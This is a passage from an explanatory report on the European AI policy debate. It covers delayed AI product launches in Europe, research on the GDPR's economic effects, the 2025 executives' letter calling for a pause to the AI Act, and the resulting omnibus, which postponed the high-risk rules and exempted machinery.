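| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | No training on European users' posts |
| Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

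The signatories were right that Europeans would get some products late, but the history of Meta AI undermines the reason they gave. Meta launched a text-only version in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on European users' posts, so it could evidently offer a useful assistant without them.

Meta released Llama 3.2 six days after the letter. Its licence excluded European developers from the multimodal models, which harmed those who wanted to build on them. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, days before it announced that it would resume training in Europe, so uncertainty about training data was probably not its only concern. Europe still had open multimodal models, including Pixtral 12B, which Mistral had released about a week before the letter.

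### What the GDPR did to other industries

Economists have measured the GDPR's effects on businesses, mostly in the first years after 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on data use. It compares European companies with similar American ones before and after the law took effect, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. The European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than they otherwise would have, as if data had become 20% more expensive.

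Investment also fell, at least at first. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European and American start-ups and found 17.6% fewer venture deals in Europe in the first months after GDPR took effect, with 39.6% less money in the average deal. Some of this drop may be deals that investors only postponed.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the disappearance of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. These findings rely heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes in those years may explain part of the result.

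The law also seems to have favoured large suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and analytics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers that websites used had recovered.

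Together, these studies make it credible that the GDPR has economic costs, especially for small companies, and AI start-ups probably face similar fixed costs for lawyers and documentation. However, the studies' percentages do not apply to AI developers. Most of the studies compare companies under the GDPR with companies outside it, but an American developer that trains on Europeans' posts must also comply, so the law disadvantages European developers less than the comparison suggests. Legislators also intended some of the reduction in stored data, and the studies of data use and investment do not measure the benefit to privacy.

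These four studies also measure the effect of the whole law, whereas the signatories complained about inconsistent decisions under it. Testing that complaint would require comparing AI developers whose authorities disagreed with each other to developers whose authorities agreed, and none of the studies does this.

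## What did the 2025 "stop the clock" letter ask for, and how much did it get?

In a letter of 3 July 2025, executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before the AI Act's key obligations took effect. The delay would cover high-risk systems, whose rules were due in August 2026, and general-purpose models, whose rules were due within weeks. The EU AI Champions Initiative gave "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules" as reasons for the delay. The first reason follows from the missing standards and code of practice. The second is more ambitious, and it weakens the first, since a company that expects simpler rules has little reason to prepare for the ones already adopted.

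The signatories did not say which obligations were too complex. Hugo Weber of Mirakl was more specific in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He said his company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", but that nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns a deployer into a provider with much heavier duties. He also complained that national regulators interpreted the law differently. Clear guidance would solve the problem of definition, and coordination among regulators would solve the inconsistency. A delay would only leave time to do both.

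Three days before the executives' letter, about 30 founders and investors published a similar appeal. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Anton Osika of the software company Lovable and Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia signed it. Julia Elf, Schildt's co-founder in a new venture, argued that big companies could afford compliance teams, while start-ups might move elsewhere.

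### Why Siemens and SAP were not on the list

Some reports, including *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), wrongly counted Siemens as a signatory. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, had refused to sign a letter asking for a pause, though it may have been a different letter. He wanted the EU to revise the law during the pause, not bring back a stricter version afterwards, according to *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, osna.fm's summary of his interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. That objection would apply to any letter that asked mainly for time.

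SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, joined in the criticism but gave no reason for not signing the letter in the published accounts of the interview. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) reported that he wanted the EU to reform access to data first. He also said that no customer's AI project had stalled for lack of data centres.

### How officials and critics answered

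The Commission turned the executives down the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," as reported by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. He was speaking about legal deadlines already in force. Another spokesperson said "all options remain open" for the simplification package due later that year, so the Commission had not ruled out changing those deadlines through a new law.

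On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts opposed both a delay and any reopening of the Act in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They feared that simplification would turn into deregulation, as they believed it had with the EU's sustainability laws. They also found it "especially regrettable" that companies complained about late standards, because they thought industry was mainly responsible for the lateness. They cited industry's heavy influence on the drafting, but that doesn't show that companies slowed it down. Late standards would also affect companies with no seat on the drafting committees, whoever was to blame.

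AI researchers had defended the code of practice before the executives wrote. On 25 June more than 40 signatories, among them the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, urged von der Leyen to resist lobbying against it. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports their argument that most of the code's obligations would apply to only five to fifteen companies and overlapped with what those companies already did. The signatories also wanted a stricter code, with compulsory outside testing of the riskiest models.

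The most direct reply was *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in drafting the code. They pointed out that the duties were in the Act itself, which companies had been able to read for a year, and that the code was just one way to meet them. They also noted that Mistral's Arthur Mensch had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. They were right about the law but understated the practical difficulty. A developer could know that it had to assess systemic risks without knowing what kind of assessment the Commission would accept.

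### The code appears and the duties apply

The code of practice came out a week after the letter, and the duties for general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August as planned. The Commission could not enforce them for another year, or two years for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI within a month of asking for a two-year delay. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that it was among the first 26 companies to sign, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs is the only other company from the July letter on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The absence of the rest is weak evidence of their views, because insurers,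 airlines and supermarkets seldom develop the general-purpose models that the code covers.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited the executives' letter as support in a statement reproduced in Mondaq's *A look back at the controversial publication*. Meta did sign a later code on labelling AI-generated content, along with Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and, as a deployer, Lufthansa, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

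### How "no pause" became a delay

Governments had been discussing a postponement for weeks before the executives asked for one. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* described a Polish-led plan to pause the Act until the technical standards existed. Poland, which then held the Council presidency, promoted the plan to ministers on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The Czech government wanted a delay of at least two years. Table.Media reported that Germany's digital minister was "very open" to longer deadlines. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that if the standards were late, "we must not rule out postponing certain parts", according to Stieffatre's *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

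In a speech on 16 September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause in the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi 2025, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He wanted authorities to rely more on judging models by their real-world performance after release. The July signatories had invoked his 2024 report for the Commission on Europe's competitiveness, which warned of "complexity and risk of overlaps and inconsistencies" between the AI Act and the GDPR, as Pinsent Masons recalled.

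Draghi asked for less than the executives had. He said the first rules had taken effect "without major complications" and that the code and guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what, so he saw no need to suspend the general-purpose rules. His argument for the pause he did support is weakened by the fact that some drawbacks of a rule become visible only when companies have to follow it, so a pause also delays evidence of those drawbacks.

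In late September, EU governments were still divided over delaying the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Denmark, which held the Council presidency, backed a delay. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that companies could not comply without the right standards and guidelines.

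The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from the changes to data law to finish it before August 2026. The Commission had suggested flexible starting dates with a final deadline, but Parliament insisted on fixed ones. Negotiations failed on 29 April 2026 but succeeded on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The law entered into force on 27 July.

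### What the executives got

| Rules | Original start | Start after a two-year delay | Actual start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |

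The executives got two thirds of the requested delay for stand-alone systems, half for products and nothing for general-purpose models. The comparison is slightly unfair to them on products, because they mentioned only the August 2026 date and may not have expected two more years on top of the later date for products. They also lost less on general-purpose models than the table suggests, because the original Act already gave models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, which is exactly the extra time they wanted.

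The signatories also got some simplification. Cooley, a law firm, lists lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies, a weaker duty to train staff in AI, and a narrower definition of "safety component". An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure endangers nobody. But Parliament and the Council refused to abolish registration for systems that providers classify as not high-risk, and they added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. White & Case concludes that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

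### The machinery exemption

The omnibus's largest substantive change was to move machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, whereas for Section B those requirements have to come through the product law. The Commission must now write health and safety requirements for AI into the machinery rules, so manufacturers deal with one set of rules, though they do not yet know everything it will require.

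AI Law Wiki attributes the exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and by Siemens and ASML. ASML had signed the July letter, but Siemens had not. If that account is right, Siemens won a change to the rules themselves, as Busch had wanted.

Parliament had wanted to move all the Section A products, including medical devices. In *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), an open letter of 11 March, organisations warned that this would fragment the law and eventually burden companies more. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, a joint letter with other rights groups, objected that Parliament's version would weaken protection for patients and require thirteen more sets of rules. The critics partly succeeded, because only machinery moved in the end. They failed to stop the delay, so people applying for jobs or loans will wait sixteen months longer for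 the Act's high-risk safeguards. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the deal for weakening protection, while the industry associations CCIA and DigitalEurope called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

### Did the letter bring about the delay?

The result suggests that late standards mattered most. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which still lacked standards, but not the general-purpose rules, since the code for those had arrived. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, counted only 15 published standards out of 45 and asked for a delay until August 2027 at the earliest. Legislators delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by four months more than that, but did not accept the association's other condition, that enforcement start only six months after the standards and other tools were ready.

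Standards cannot explain the machinery exemption, and they do not rule out lobbying as a reason for the delay. CEWSE (2025), a note from a Polish university centre, attributes the continued consideration of a pause to "heavy industry lobbying" and fear of falling behind the United States and China. It does not single out the July letter. The US Chamber of Commerce also pressed for a delay, supporting the Polish plan in a statement by Helzer and Torres (2025) on the day Poland presented it. Caroli and Uuk blamed the late code partly on American companies and the Trump administration. But the dates for the general-purpose rules, which affect the big American developers most directly, did not change.

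The July signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement, so they knew they were joining an existing campaign. A week after their letter, a source told Kroet that the Commission was considering a delay if standards were late, but only for high-risk systems. Virkkunen had described much the same condition in June. The letter may have made it easier for governments to agree, but no official has credited it with the decision, and its most distinctive demand, a delay for general-purpose models, failed.

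### Do the rules hold back AI across industry?

The signatories also claimed that EU regulation jeopardised the ability of "all industries to deploy AI". The high-risk rules have never applied, so nobody can measure their effect directly. The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the law was final. The Commission published no impact assessment with the omnibus, as Amnesty International and its co-signatories complained.

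In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. A company without a quality management system would pay far more, since setting one up could cost as much as €330,000, according to a study by the think tank CEPS that the Commission had paid for.

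Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. His centre belongs to a think tank partly funded by technology companies. The CEPS researchers replied that he had applied their figures to all AI investment, although they expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk, and had assumed that companies weren't already doing any of the required work. Their objection refutes the €31 billion total, but the study's cost estimates still apply to a small company that builds a single high-risk system and has no quality management in place.

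The share of EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2025 it was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. The AI Act applies in both countries, so most of that gap must have other causes, such as skills, company size and digital infrastructure. Adoption might still have grown faster without the Act, particularly in hiring or lending, where companies could have held back because they expected the high-risk rules.

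Regulation appears more important in surveys of companies, but the results depend partly on who runs the survey and which companies are asked. In Eurostat's publicly funded survey, companies that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise. In 2025, Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, found that legal uncertainty and a lack of technical know-how tied as the most common obstacles, each named by about half of companies. In a survey that Amazon's cloud business commissioned from Strand Partners the same year, about two thirds of European businesses said they did not understand their responsibilities under the AI Act. This supports the executives' complaint about unclear rules, though a company can be confused about a law that barely affects it.

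### What executives asked for next

Busch still called overregulation the biggest obstacle, especially at European level, in Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), an interview published on 23 November. His specific requests were now about data. He wanted manufacturers to be able to use the data their products generate, and he wanted the law to protect trade secrets better. Siemens had registered its lobbying for both changes in August, in *Digital Omnibus / Änderung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)* (2026). Busch also wanted a genuine single market, and suggested that groups of at least nine countries could go ahead with common rules if all 27 could not agree.

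The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), a letter of 15 October, put more weight on money. In it, 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and business leaders told EU heads of government that Europe had far less money and computing power than its rivals, and was far less able to turn start-ups into large companies. The signatories include Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of ElevenLabs and Lovable, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026). ElevenLabs' chief executive had also signed the July 2025 letter, and Lovable's co-founder had signed the one in Sifted.

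Simplification is still the first of their five priorities. They called the first digital omnibus "a welcome start" and asked for a single set of company rules valid in every member state. But they also wanted the EU's 2028–2034 budget to set aside money for AI, pension funds and insurers to invest in growing companies, governments to buy European technology, and research institutes to have enough funding and computing power to keep scientists in Europe. Busch, by contrast, said that industrial AI, his own field, does not require huge subsidies because German companies will pay for it themselves and use data they already have.
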